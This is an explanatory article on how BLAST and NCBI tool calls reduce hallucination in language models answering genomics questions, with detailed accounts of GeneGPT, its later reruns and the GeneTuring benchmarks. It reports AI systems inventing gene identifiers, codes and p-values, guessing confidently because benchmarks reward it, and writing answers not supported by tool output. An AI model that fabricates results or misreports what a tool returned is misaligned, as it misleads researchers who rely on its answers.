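# Using BLAST and Other Bioinformatics Tools to Reduce Hallucination in Language Model Answers

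## What a sequence search does, and how a language model hands one over

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as A, C, G and T. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written with an alphabet of twenty letters. Laboratories deposit the sequences they read in public databases such as GenBank, which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs. Each record has a unique identifier called an accession number. For instance, Ensembl, a European genome database, uses ENSP00000269305 for the standard form of p53, a human protein of 393 amino acids that helps to suppress tumours. The digits are unrelated to the protein, so anyone who wants its sequence has to look it up. To identify an unknown piece of DNA, a researcher has to compare it with the sequences in the databases.

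People now also put such questions to general language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. A model without access to a database often replies with a species, chromosome position or identifier that is plausible but wrong. This is usually called hallucination, which here means a confident answer that is false or has no source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word more narrowly, for "confident, plausible falsehoods". An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), mentions a common alternative definition, text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The wider definition used here suits sequence questions because it includes correct guesses, which are no more trustworthy than wrong ones. A model that names a human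 chromosome at random will be right about one time in 24.

The usual remedy is to have the model call an external program for the result instead of generating it itself. For an unidentified sequence, that program is usually BLAST, the Basic Local Alignment Search Tool. In *GeneGPT*, which describes the first system of this kind, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) call sequence alignment "easy with the BLAST tool, but almost impossible" for a model that only predicts text.

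### How BLAST finds and scores a match

An alignment places two sequences side by side so that matching letters line up. BLAST looks for local alignments, in which part of one sequence resembles part of another. Most proteins consist of modules that also occur in other proteins, and comparing sequences from end to end would miss many of these shared modules.

NCBI's handbook chapter *The BLAST Sequence Analysis Tool* describes the procedure. BLAST first turns the query (the sequence the user submits) into a set of short "words" of fixed length. According to NCBI's *Common URL API*, the documentation for software that submits searches, the default length is 11 letters for blastn (which compares DNA with DNA), 3 for blastp (which compares proteins), and 28 for megaBLAST (a version for very similar DNA). BLAST then scans every sequence in the database for these words, and each match becomes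 a seed.

The program extends the alignment from a seed without gaps, adding to the score for each match and subtracting for each mismatch. The blastn defaults are +2 and −3, so 40 aligned letters with 38 matches and 2 mismatches score 70. For proteins, a table named BLOSUM62 gives a score for every pair of amino acids. If an extension scores well enough, BLAST extends it again, this time allowing gaps, where one sequence has letters that the other lacks. To save time and memory, BLAST keeps only the score and extent of each match at this stage. A last pass, the traceback, works out where the gaps lie, and the report lists the best matches first. The seeds make the search fast enough for databases of billions of letters, but BLAST can miss a distant relative that shares no word with the query.

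A raw score of 70 means little by itself. Citing one without its scoring system, as NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores* puts it, is like citing a distance without a unit. BLAST therefore converts the raw score S into a bit score, S′ = (λS − ln K) / ln 2, where λ and K are constants for the scoring system in use. The bit score gives the E-value, the number of matches at least as good that one would expect from chance alone in a database of that size:

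E = m · n · 2^(−S′)

Here m is the length of the query and n is the total length of the database, which BLAST treats as one long sequence. Doubling either length doubles the number of chance matches, and each extra bit of score halves it.

Suppose a query of 100 letters finds a match with a bit score of 50 in a database of 10 billion letters. The product m · n is 10^12, and 2^50 is about 1.13 × 10^15, so E is about 0.0009. Fewer than one search in a thousand would give such a match by chance. If the database were 100 times larger, the same alignment would have an E of about 0.09. Roughly one search in twelve would then produce at least one chance match, since the probability of that is 1 − e^(−E). The alignment would need nearly 57 bits to keep its original E-value. (BLAST's own figures would be slightly lower, because it corrects both lengths for the fact that a good alignment cannot begin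 at the very end of a sequence.) *Similarity searching II* (2018), a set of university lecture slides, gives the rule of thumb that 50 bits is "almost always significant", but that rule is not safe for the larger database in this example.

An E-value is specific to one query, one database and one set of scoring rules. NCBI keeps adding records, so the database size, n, changes. A model may have been trained on thousands of BLAST reports, but none of them contains the E-value for a new sequence searched against today's database.

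Interpreting even a correctly computed E-value takes some judgement. As many as a quarter of the residues in protein sequences lie in stretches where a few amino acids dominate, and two such stretches can score very well without being related. NCBI advises leaving such stretches out of the comparison.

### Why a model writes down an answer anyway

A language model trained to predict the next word learns whatever recurs in its training text, such as the layout of a BLAST report or the form of an identifier. Every identifier in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, consists of "GO:" and seven digits, and a model learns that form easily. Which digits go with which function is harder to learn, because no rule connects them. For example, kidney development is GO:0001822 and kidney morphogenesis is GO:0060993.

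Kalai and colleagues turn this contrast into a theorem. They imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, and use the language model to sort it: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| (not the E-value) is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of the training text. For facts without a pattern the sorting goes badly, and the two corrections are usually small. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A Gene Ontology term has one right number and nearly ten million wrong ones that look just as good. In a simplified setting the theorem yields a rule: the hallucination rate should be at least about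 the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors at all. Capitals of countries, which recur constantly, come out right.

The theorem covers a model straight after this first stage of training. Later stages could teach it to say that it does not know, but the tests developers use to compare models mostly discourage this. Kalai and colleagues point to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right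 exceeds L / (1 + L). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3, but tests commonly have no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

Tests on biological identifiers fit this account. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and three other models of that period the names of Gene Ontology terms and asked for their identifiers. The models recalled only a small fraction correctly and did better on terms that appear often on the web.

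Newer models still invent identifiers. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes they produced did not exist in the current US edition. When the researchers marked which phrases to code, only 35% to 52% of the codes that did exist were correct. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival coding system, and its software helped to label the test data, so the accuracy figures deserve some caution, but the figures for nonexistent codes do not depend on those labels.

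An identifier can also be real but belong to something else. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes references in published papers that pair an invented title and authors with an identifier that leads to an unrelated article. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

Language models can also make up numbers that only a calculation can supply. *Gene Set Summarization using Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT models on summarizing what groups of genes do. Some of the summaries included p-values, the standard measure of how easily chance could explain a result, although nobody had requested any. The p-values looked plausible, but the models had made them up. They did the same when asked for p-values directly. An E-value from a model that has not run BLAST is no more reliable than these p-values.

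### One tool call from question to answer

A language model produces only text, so it depends on other software to run a search. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that contains the name of a tool and its arguments (the values the tool needs). The software carries out the request, often through an API (an interface that lets programs query a database or tool), and adds the output to the text that the model continues from. An agent is a model together with software that lets it repeat this process until a task is done.

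*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a shared platform for such agents. As of July 2026, the platform offers more than 2,700 scientific tools, including BLAST. Suppose a user pastes in 200 letters of DNA and asks which organism they come from. A good answer takes six steps. The model must decide to call a tool, choose the right one and fill in the arguments. The software must then execute the call, and the model must read the output and report it.

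The model first decides whether to call the search tool, since it can always skip the call and write a species name straight away. Listing the available tools lets the model call them but doesn't require it to, and developers often add an instruction to use them.

To help choose among thousands of tools, ToolUniverse has a component that matches the request against tool descriptions by keyword, by similarity of meaning, or by asking a language model. Zitnik Lab's *Blast Tools* documents its two BLAST entries, BLAST_nucleotide_search for DNA and BLAST_protein_search for proteins. If the DNA codes for a protein, however, NCBI considers it almost always better to translate the DNA and compare proteins, because proteins preserve traces of common descent for longer.

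The DNA tool requires one argument, the sequence. The user or model may also set the database, the E-value cut-off and the maximum number of hits. The model generates the sequence piece by piece, like any other text, so it can drop a letter while copying, and BLAST will still run on 199 of the 200 letters. A silent error is a call that runs without an error message but returns results for a different question from the one asked, and wrong arguments are an obvious cause.

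Ordinary program code executes the model's request, and anyone can read it in Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.blast_tool*. If the model omits the optional arguments, the code uses the database nt (NCBI's general nucleotide collection), an E-value cut-off of 10 and a limit of 50 hits. It rejects any sequence shorter than ten letters, including an empty one. A ten-letter DNA query passes this check, but a search with the default word length needs an 11-letter word as its seed, which a query that short cannot contain. The code then passes the search to Biopython, a widely used library, which submits it to NCBI, receives a request number, and checks about once a minute whether the result is ready.

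Since late September 2024, NCBI has redirected nt searches sent by software to a different database, core_nt, according to its *2024 BLAST NEWS* (2024). *Changes coming to NCBI Web blast in August 2024* describes core_nt as nt without most chromosome sequences of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. NCBI's API has an experimental setting that prevents the switch, but the Biopython function has no argument for it. The switch probably does no harm to common searches, and NCBI expects it to improve results. But a search with a fragment of animal DNA from between genes could miss a match that is in nt but not in core_nt. The E-values also change, because n is now the size of core_nt.

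The search returns a structured record. For each hit, it gives the identifier and description of the matching sequence, the raw and bit scores, the E-value, the number of identical letters, the coordinates and the aligned text. The record also repeats the query, so a program could compare it with what the user pasted in. The database name appears twice, once deep in the record, where it comes from NCBI's report, and once at the top level, where it only repeats the database requested in the call. A model that reads just the top level will therefore state that it searched nt.

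The outcomes that a model has to tell apart are these:

| What happened | What the tool returns | What follows for the user's question |
|---|---|---|
| The call contained no sequence | Error: "Missing required parameter: sequence" | Nothing; the model has to repair the call |
| The sequence had fewer than ten letters | Error: "Sequence too short (minimum 10 residues)" | Nothing |
| NCBI refused the search, or the connection broke | Error: "BLAST search failed", followed by the reason | Nothing; the model can retry or admit the failure |
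| The search ran and found no match | Success, with a hit count of 0 | This database holds no match under these settings |
| The search ran and found matches | Success, with up to 50 hits by default | The hits are candidates, and their E-values show how strong |

An error message helps because it usually shows what to fix. Biopython's code includes an NCBI message reporting a DNA sequence in a search meant for protein, and ToolUniverse passes such messages on. The two rows marked "success" are easier to misinterpret. Zero hits does not mean the organism is unknown to science. With a cut-off of 10, the list may include matches expected several times by chance in any search, so even the first hit can be worthless.

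Once BLAST returns its output, the model writes the answer without further input from the tool. It may name the species in the top hit and omit five others that matched equally well. It may also round an E-value wrongly, or write what it would have written without the search. ToolUniverse can log every call with its arguments, so a person can later compare the answer with the output.

### Structures, statistics and the limits of the handover

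A language model can call other programs in the same way. A structure viewer or database takes a protein's identifier and returns its three-dimensional shape, so the model need not describe the fold from memory. In one of Gao and colleagues' worked examples, an agent looked up BLM, a human DNA repair protein of 1,417 amino acids. The predicted structure had an average confidence of only 60.5 out of 100. Another call found laboratory structures of the protein's core, which were a better basis for drug design.

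A statistics package computes p-values, just as BLAST computes E-values. Another example uses DESeq2, a standard program for finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions. Given counts for 63,677 genes in eight samples of airway cells, half of them treated with the drug dexamethasone, DESeq2 found 4,028 genes that differed. The request asked the agent to control for the donor of each sample, which the agent had to include in the statistical model. If it had left the donor out, DESeq2 would still have returned a list of genes with exact p-values, but for a different question from the one in the request.

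So delegation can guarantee that a program computed the result from the inputs it received, which is a real gain over an E-value that a model made up. It cannot guarantee that the inputs expressed the user's question, or that the final answer matches the output. When Born and colleagues had models pick each code from a list of five that a search had retrieved, the models almost stopped inventing codes. GPT-5.2 invented none and each Claude model invented one. But they were choosing wrong codes from the list, and F1, which combines the share of chosen codes that were right with the share of expected codes that the model found, fell from 44–61% to 19–23%. The researchers used a simple, untuned search, so better retrieval might well raise the scores.

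Small error rates also compound along the chain. If each of the six steps succeeds 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole call succeeds about 89% of the time (0.98^6). A perfect execution step would raise that only to about 90%, because the other five steps can still fail. A question that needs two calls in a row drops to 78%. To reach 99% over six steps, each would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Real steps are not independent. An agent can notice an error message and try again, which raises the true success rate above this estimate, but a wrong sequence or database that raises no error spoils every later step.

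Gao and colleagues measured how access to ToolUniverse affects accuracy on two parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. On 60 questions that require database lookups, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 went from 56.7% correct to 78.3%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 81.1% to 92.8%. On 70 questions about sequences, both agents already scored above 90% without ToolUniverse, and they rose to 99.5% and 96.2% with it. Refusals on safety grounds counted as wrong, which lowered the Claude scores. Codex was also told to use the tools, an instruction it did not get in its comparison run, so some of its gain may come from the instruction.

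## GeneGPT and later attempts to reproduce it

GeneGPT, from 2023, is the system that later researchers studying genomics questions rerun, copy or try to beat. Jin and colleagues built it by giving a long prompt to Codex, an existing OpenAI model trained on program code, and writing a short program that sent Codex's requests to NCBI. A model trained on code is good at writing web addresses and reading raw database output. Codex could also take in 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than any other model available to them.

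### The prompt and the loop

The prompt contains a one-sentence instruction, two passages of documentation, four worked demonstrations and the user's question, in that order. One passage describes E-utilities, NCBI's API for looking up records on genes, variants, diseases and sequences, and the other describes the API for BLAST. A request to either API is a web address that includes the arguments. An E-utilities lookup usually takes two requests. The first uses esearch to find the record numbers that match a search term, and the second uses efetch or esummary to retrieve those records.

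Each demonstration shows a whole exchange. One begins with a question about the official symbol of the gene LMP10. A search of the gene database returns three record numbers, and all three records are then fetched. One record is for a mouse gene, one is for a human gene, and the third is an obsolete entry that NCBI has merged into the human one. The demonstration ends with the human gene's symbol, PSMB10.

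In the demonstrations, an arrow (->) separates each address from its result. Codex continues the text in the same style, so it writes an address and then an arrow. The software stops it there, sends the address to NCBI, pastes the raw reply after the arrow and lets Codex continue. Codex can then write another address or an answer. A blank line ends the run, and the software takes whatever follows the word "Answer" as the final answer. No step checks that the request fits the question or that the answer fits the reply.

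A BLAST search goes through this loop twice, because NCBI uses one command, Put, to submit a search and another, Get, to fetch the result. The BLAST demonstration starts from 128 letters of human DNA. Its first address contains Put, the program, the database nt, the sequence and a limit of five hits. NCBI replies with a web page containing a request ID, which GeneGPT's software extracts and adds to the text. The second address contains Get and the ID, and returns the BLAST report. All five hits match the full 128 letters, each with an E-value of 3 × 10^−58.

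The answer in this demonstration places the sequence on chromosome 15 at positions 91,950,805 to 91,950,932, but only the chromosome comes from the BLAST output. Three of the five hits are versions of the whole chromosome, or nearly all of it, and on them the match ends at 72,494,162, 89,712,685 and 85,572,494. The other two are records far too short to contain such a position. The position can therefore only come from the benchmark's answer key, and a model that imitates the example will write down a position whether or not the output contains it.

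### Results on nine tasks

The test questions come from *GeneTuring tests GPT models in genomics* (Hou and Ji, 2023), which has 600 questions in twelve tasks. Jin and colleagues used the nine tasks that NCBI's resources could help with, each with 50 questions. Several concern SNPs, single positions in the genome where people's DNA differs. Each SNP has an identifier that starts with "rs". Jin and colleagues compared GeneGPT with other systems, including ChatGPT and the new Bing, Microsoft's chatbot with web search.

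| Task | ChatGPT | New Bing | GeneGPT, full prompt | GeneGPT, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol for a gene's other name | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gene symbol for an Ensembl identifier | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gene associated with a SNP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Chromosome of a SNP | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
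| Genes related to a disease | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Whether a gene codes for protein | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Position of human DNA in the genome | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Species that DNA comes from | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

GeneGPT's lead is largest when the answer is in a specialized database that search engines do not index, as with SNPs and raw sequences. New Bing did better on genes related to a disease, probably because many web pages discuss them.

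Jin and colleagues arrived at the short prompt in the last column by removing each part of the full prompt in turn, then trying each part alone. With documentation alone, GeneGPT failed on all nine tasks. With only the LMP10 demonstration, it did about as well as with the full prompt on everything except the two sequence tasks. Performance on those two dropped sharply without the BLAST demonstration but didn't change without the BLAST documentation. The short prompt keeps only the LMP10 and BLAST demonstrations, and it scored slightly higher than the full one.

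Smaller models need more than the short prompt. In *Beyond GeneGPT*, Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025) reran the method with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The version with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged 0.84 with the full prompt and 0.81 with the short one. The version with 32 billion fell from 0.84 to 0.47. It converted all 50 Ensembl identifiers correctly with the full prompt and none with the short one.

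### Questions that need several lookups

Jin and colleagues also wrote GeneHop, a set of three tasks in which the result of one lookup becomes an argument of the next. They reused GeneTuring's SNPs, diseases and genes, and added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to split the question into steps. When asked what the gene associated with a certain SNP does, GeneGPT first found the gene, LRRC23. It then used the gene's record number from the same output, which saved a search. A question about cleft palate took four calls, although no demonstration had more than two.

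GeneGPT averaged 0.50 on GeneHop, compared with 0.24 for New Bing. GeneGPT scored 0.55 on the function of a SNP's gene and 0.28 on the other names of a gene that contains a given sequence, while New Bing scored 0 on both. New Bing did slightly better on the chromosome locations of disease genes, scoring 0.71 to GeneGPT's 0.67, drawing mostly on web pages that mention the disease and the location together. The graders also accepted partial matches from New Bing on that task but required exact matches from GeneGPT.

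### Where the errors arose

The researchers sorted GeneGPT's errors by hand. The GeneTuring counts are for the short prompt, with which GeneGPT made no errors on the three tasks missing from this table.

| Task | Wrong API or database | Wrong arguments | Answer missed in the output | Answer not in the output | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
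| Chromosome of a SNP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genes related to a disease | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Position of human DNA | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 42 |
| Species of DNA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GeneHop: function of a SNP's gene | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GeneHop: location of disease genes | 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| GeneHop: other names from a sequence | 0 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Wrong arguments account for one of the 101 errors on single lookups and 37 of the 85 on GeneHop. In the single-lookup case, GeneGPT included the "rs" prefix in a SNP identifier, but the API takes only the digits. GeneGPT wrote correct requests easily when the question supplied the values, but had much more trouble when it had to take them from earlier output.

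All the wrong-database errors came from questions about diseases. For instance, GeneGPT searched the gene database for the name of an immune deficiency when it should have searched OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. In the 17 failures on gene locations, GeneGPT made the correct API call, but NCBI's gene database has no entry for genes such as AC093802.1. Jin and colleagues do not report how often GeneGPT then reported no result and how often it guessed, so the table cannot give a hallucination rate.

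An answer counted as an error can still be true. GeneGPT correctly described SEPTIN11 as a filament-forming cytoskeletal GTPase, but got only half a point because the expected answer also mentioned the processes the protein takes part in. The score of 0.55 on that task implies that 13 of the 29 answers counted as errors earned half credit.

The human alignment score of 0.44 also consists mostly of half credits. The task gives a stretch of human DNA and asks for its chromosome and exact position. The same stretch has different coordinates in different versions of the reference genome, the agreed sequence used to number positions. The questions don't specify a version, so Jin and colleagues gave half a point for the right chromosome with the wrong position. The error counts list 42 of the 50 answers under "other" and seven where GeneGPT missed the answer, which leaves one fully correct. If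 the 42 each received half a point and the seven received none, the total is 22 out of 50, or 0.44. GeneGPT therefore found the right chromosome about 86% of the time and the expected position once. That one success could be the demonstration question, which came from the same task and was included in the prompt with its answer.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5, which got no exact matches and half credit on 45 of 50 questions. They explain that the answer key uses the reference genome hg38, while hits in NCBI's general database often come from older versions or from separate pieces of DNA. This is probably the main cause, but half credit does not distinguish a position that is correct in another version from an invented one. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the two positions on chromosome 8 are almost six million letters apart.

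Searching the right database largely solves the problem. *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs BLAST on a local copy of hg38 whenever a question concerns human DNA. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system gave the exact position for 94% of the human sequences in a newer version of the benchmark.

### How much of the lead came from the tools

The scores of 0.83, 0.44 and 0.12 come from different graders. Jin and colleagues took the other models' results from Hou and Ji, who had scored 10,800 answers by hand. A program graded GeneGPT's answers and accepted only exact matches on most tasks, which, if anything, should have lowered its score. The half credits raised its average, but it would still be 0.78 without them.

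GeneGPT also had examples of two of the tasks in its prompt, and the other models had none. Without those two tasks, GeneGPT's average rises to 0.88 and New Bing's to 0.47, so the examples do not explain GeneGPT's lead.

A more serious weakness is that Jin and colleagues report no run of Codex without tools, so their comparison mixes the effect of the tools with differences between models. Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, tested the same models with and without GeneGPT's method on GeneTuring's questions about disease genes. GPT-4o alone got 56% right. Calculated from the differences they report, its score was about 59% with GeneGPT's full prompt and 64% with the short one. The smaller GPT-4o-mini got 33% alone, about 29% with the full prompt and 32% with the short one, so the tools did not help it.

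GeneGPT's method made GPT-4o much less accurate on another set of 798 questions, about which gene matters most in how a certain drug treats a certain disease. GPT-4o got 69.8% right from memory but only 42.7% to 44.0% with GeneGPT. No demonstration in the prompt deals with drugs, so the model was using tools and examples that did not fit the questions. Joy and Su were promoting a rival system, which supplies the model with facts from 61 sources and got 78.6% right. Their benchmark gave that system an advantage over GeneGPT by supplying drug and disease names already matched to database entries, but this does not affect the comparison between GeneGPT and the model alone.

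Tools that suit the questions can greatly improve accuracy. Abdelsalam and colleagues tested six models on 1,600 questions. The best model got 253 right without tools, while all six got between 952 and 1,158 right with GeneGenie's tools. But the gains were uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro with GeneGenie got only 3% of the questions about protein-coding genes right, which the researchers attributed to ambiguous database annotations and a poor prompt.

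All these scores measure retrieval more than knowledge of biology, because GeneTuring takes its answers from NCBI and the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) genome browser. GeneGPT got a perfect score on matching SNPs to their genes by querying the right database and copying the right field. This is useful, and it is the purpose of delegating questions to a database. But this kind of benchmark cannot show what happens when a database record is wrong or when the user needs it interpreted.

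### Rerunning GeneGPT with newer models

Jin and colleagues published GeneGPT's code and results, but nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly because OpenAI has withdrawn Codex. Rerunning GeneGPT now requires replacing Codex with another model, as *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Replacing GeneGPT's language model with a newer one can lower its scores. In *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026) kept the arrow ("->") that signals an API call but replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o-mini. The score on human alignment fell from 0.42 to 0.07, which means the system identified the correct chromosome in at most seven of 50 questions. Species identification fell from 0.88 to 0.62, and the average over the nine tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.67.

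The call format caused most of the problems. Codex continued whatever text it received, so it reproduced the pattern of URLs and arrows. GPT-4o-mini, a chat model, did not follow the pattern consistently, so the researchers had to add explicit instructions. When the model departed from the format, the software found no request to send, and the system got stuck in a loop and returned nothing. A user would notice this kind of failure, unlike a wrong chromosome position.

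Abedini and colleagues sorted the mistakes into three types: NCBI did not hold the answer, the software could not parse the call, or a large reply from the database made the model lose track of the question. They gave no counts but reported that parsing failures explained the poor results with the arrow, and that the other two types accounted for most of the mistakes in a second version they tested.

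The second version used ReAct, in which the model cycles through reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. GeneGPT's original ReAct version had averaged 0.54, and the new one averaged 0.78. The score on converting Ensembl identifiers rose from 0.02 to 0.92. Jin and colleagues had not described their ReAct version in detail, so Abedini and colleagues wrote their own. The improvement could therefore come from the new code as much as from the new model.

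Chen and colleagues found large differences between open models in the original loop. On the first ten questions of each task, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters averaged 0.89, slightly better than Codex's 0.84, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.19. A version of Qwen2.5 for programming averaged 0.32. It could write the addresses but failed to pick the answers out of the replies.

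Some of Qwen's remaining mistakes were silent errors. When asked which chromosome the gene RGS16 is on, it left out the argument that sorts results by relevance. The search ran normally but returned only the first few records, which can easily leave out a relevant one. GeneGPT's prompt made this mistake more likely, because its demonstrations included the argument but its documentation did not. In another case, Qwen had to find the official symbol for GalNAc-T4 and answered GALNT4, a real gene symbol. The answer key has POC1B-GALNT4, because that gene's database entry lists the name GalNAc-T4 with exactly the same capitalization, which Qwen had ignored.

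### Systems that split up the work

Chen and colleagues and Abedini and colleagues concluded that GeneGPT asks too much of a single model in a single loop. They built OpenBioLLM and GenomAgent, which divide the work among several agents. Hong and Trejo Banos (2025), in *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)*, broke it into small steps so that small models could do it. Their scores look like steady progress, but the grading changed along the way. (The averages for the two reruns follow from their published task scores.)

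| System | Average over nine tasks | Human alignment | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneGPT, short prompt | 0.83 | 0.44 | Half credit for the right chromosome |
| GeneGPT's loop with GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.07 | Same, with some answers extracted by hand |
| ReAct version with GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.31 | Same, with some answers extracted by hand |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.85 | 0.47 | Half credit; a language model grades two tasks |
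| GenomAgent | 0.93 | 0.82 | Partial credit that depends on the position |
| Nano Bio-Agents, best model | 0.98 | 0.93 | New answer key based on one reference genome |

In OpenBioLLM, a router chooses between agents for E-utilities, BLAST and web search. An evaluator checks whether the results are sufficient, and a generator writes the answer. The agents fill in a short form with the arguments, and ordinary code builds the request and always adds the sorting argument that Qwen had left out. OpenBioLLM's average score of 0.849 is barely higher than the 0.838 that one Qwen2.5 model reached with an improved prompt, a difference of about five questions in 450.

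The benefit was clearer on GeneHop, where OpenBioLLM scored 0.83 and the best single model scored 0.73. OpenBioLLM's score came from a different configuration, in which a larger model coordinated smaller ones that made the calls. When Chen and colleagues also used the larger model for the calling agents, the GeneHop score dropped to 0.79. The larger model tended to take shortcuts, such as reading a gene's location from a disease summary without looking up the gene, and its answers were less complete.

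A Qwen2.5 model grades some of OpenBioLLM's answers, and models may give higher grades to text from their own family. Chen and colleagues found that its grades agreed with human grades, but they tested this on answers from GeneGPT, which ran on Codex, so the test does not rule out a preference for Qwen's answers.

OpenBioLLM's BLAST agent also checks for results every ten seconds and stops after three retries, so a slow search produces no answer. NCBI asks that programs check each search no more than once a minute. It moves users who submit more than 100 searches in a day to a slower queue, and the two sequence tasks in GeneTuring alone require 100 searches.

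GenomAgent sends queries in parallel to NCBI, the UCSC genome browser, and the official catalogue of human gene names. When a reply is a web page, one agent writes a small program to extract the relevant part, and the system saves that program for later use. Abedini and colleagues report that the nine tasks cost $2.11 with GenomAgent, compared with $10.06 for GeneGPT's short prompt.

Abedini and colleagues also changed the partial credit on human alignment, which now depends on how closely the start and end positions agree with the answer key. They write that they applied the new rules to GeneGPT too, but the scores they list for it are identical to those of 2023. That would be very unlikely if they had rescored it, because the change affects 42 half credits. Human alignment accounts for about 40% of GenomAgent's lead over GeneGPT, and Abedini and colleagues attribute part of the gain on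 that task to the new scoring. Without human alignment, GenomAgent averages 0.94 and GeneGPT 0.88.

Another third of GenomAgent's lead comes from finding a gene's chromosome, where it scored 0.96 to GeneGPT's 0.66. This gain is easier to believe, since GeneGPT failed only on genes missing from NCBI's gene database, and GenomAgent can search other sources. But Abedini and colleagues did not test the system with individual parts removed, and they acknowledge that they cannot say which design choice produced the improvement.

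Nano Bio-Agents leaves the language model much less to decide. The model identifies the type of question, and the software retrieves a plan prewritten by people for that type. Ordinary code makes the calls, while the model extracts arguments from the question and reads the replies. Hong and Trejo Banos tried 50 models. Those with 7 to 10 billion parameters mostly scored between 88% and 97%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, at 98%. A model with one billion parameters scored 39%. GeneGPT's original method worked well with large commercial models but unpredictably with small ones.

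These percentages are not comparable with GeneGPT's 0.83, because Hong and Trejo Banos rebuilt the answer key. They used a program to locate each human sequence in a defined reference genome, which removed the ceiling of half a point. They also corrected outdated answers to match current NCBI records and excluded the 2% of questions they could not reconcile. They applied the new key to every method they tested, so their own comparisons are fair, but the key now agrees closely with the databases the system queries.

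Hong and Trejo Banos also built a mode that uses no language model to write requests or answers. It compares a new question with stored ones to find its type, extracts the arguments and calls NCBI directly. They used this mode to check the answer key. This works because every question in a task follows nearly the same template. They acknowledge that real research questions are often less clear, and that sorting questions into types will get less reliable as the number of types grows.

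## GeneTuring: comparing models with no tools, web search and NCBI tools

The first version of GeneTuring, used in the GeneGPT studies, had 50 questions per task. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) expanded it to 1,600 questions, 100 for each of 16 tasks. They gave the same questions to models with no tools, a model with web search and models connected to NCBI, so the three kinds of access can be compared directly.

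Four of the tasks are new. In one, the model translates a gene's DNA into protein. In another, it supplies the DNA at given coordinates. In the other two, it provides a program that identifies a sequence's chromosome or species.

The researchers tested ten configurations, all built on models from 2024 or earlier:

- BioGPT and BioMedLM, two small models trained on biomedical literature
- GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced, without web access
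- GPT-4o with web access, through the ChatGPT website
- GeneGPT with its full prompt and with its short one, both running on GPT-3.5 Turbo
- SeqSnap, the researchers' own application, which connects GPT-4o to BLAST and E-utilities

The researchers collected three answers per question from each configuration and graded all 48,000 answers by hand. Gemini Advanced's place in the no-web group is doubtful. According to the methods section, they used it through its website, so it may have had some access to search.

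### Four measures and a penalty

The graders first judged whether the model had understood each question, which gives a comprehension rate. Among the questions understood, they counted wholly wrong answers as hallucinations and recorded how often the model reported it could not answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that earned full or partial credit. This definition of hallucination is narrower than "false or without a source", because a lucky guess counts as accurate.

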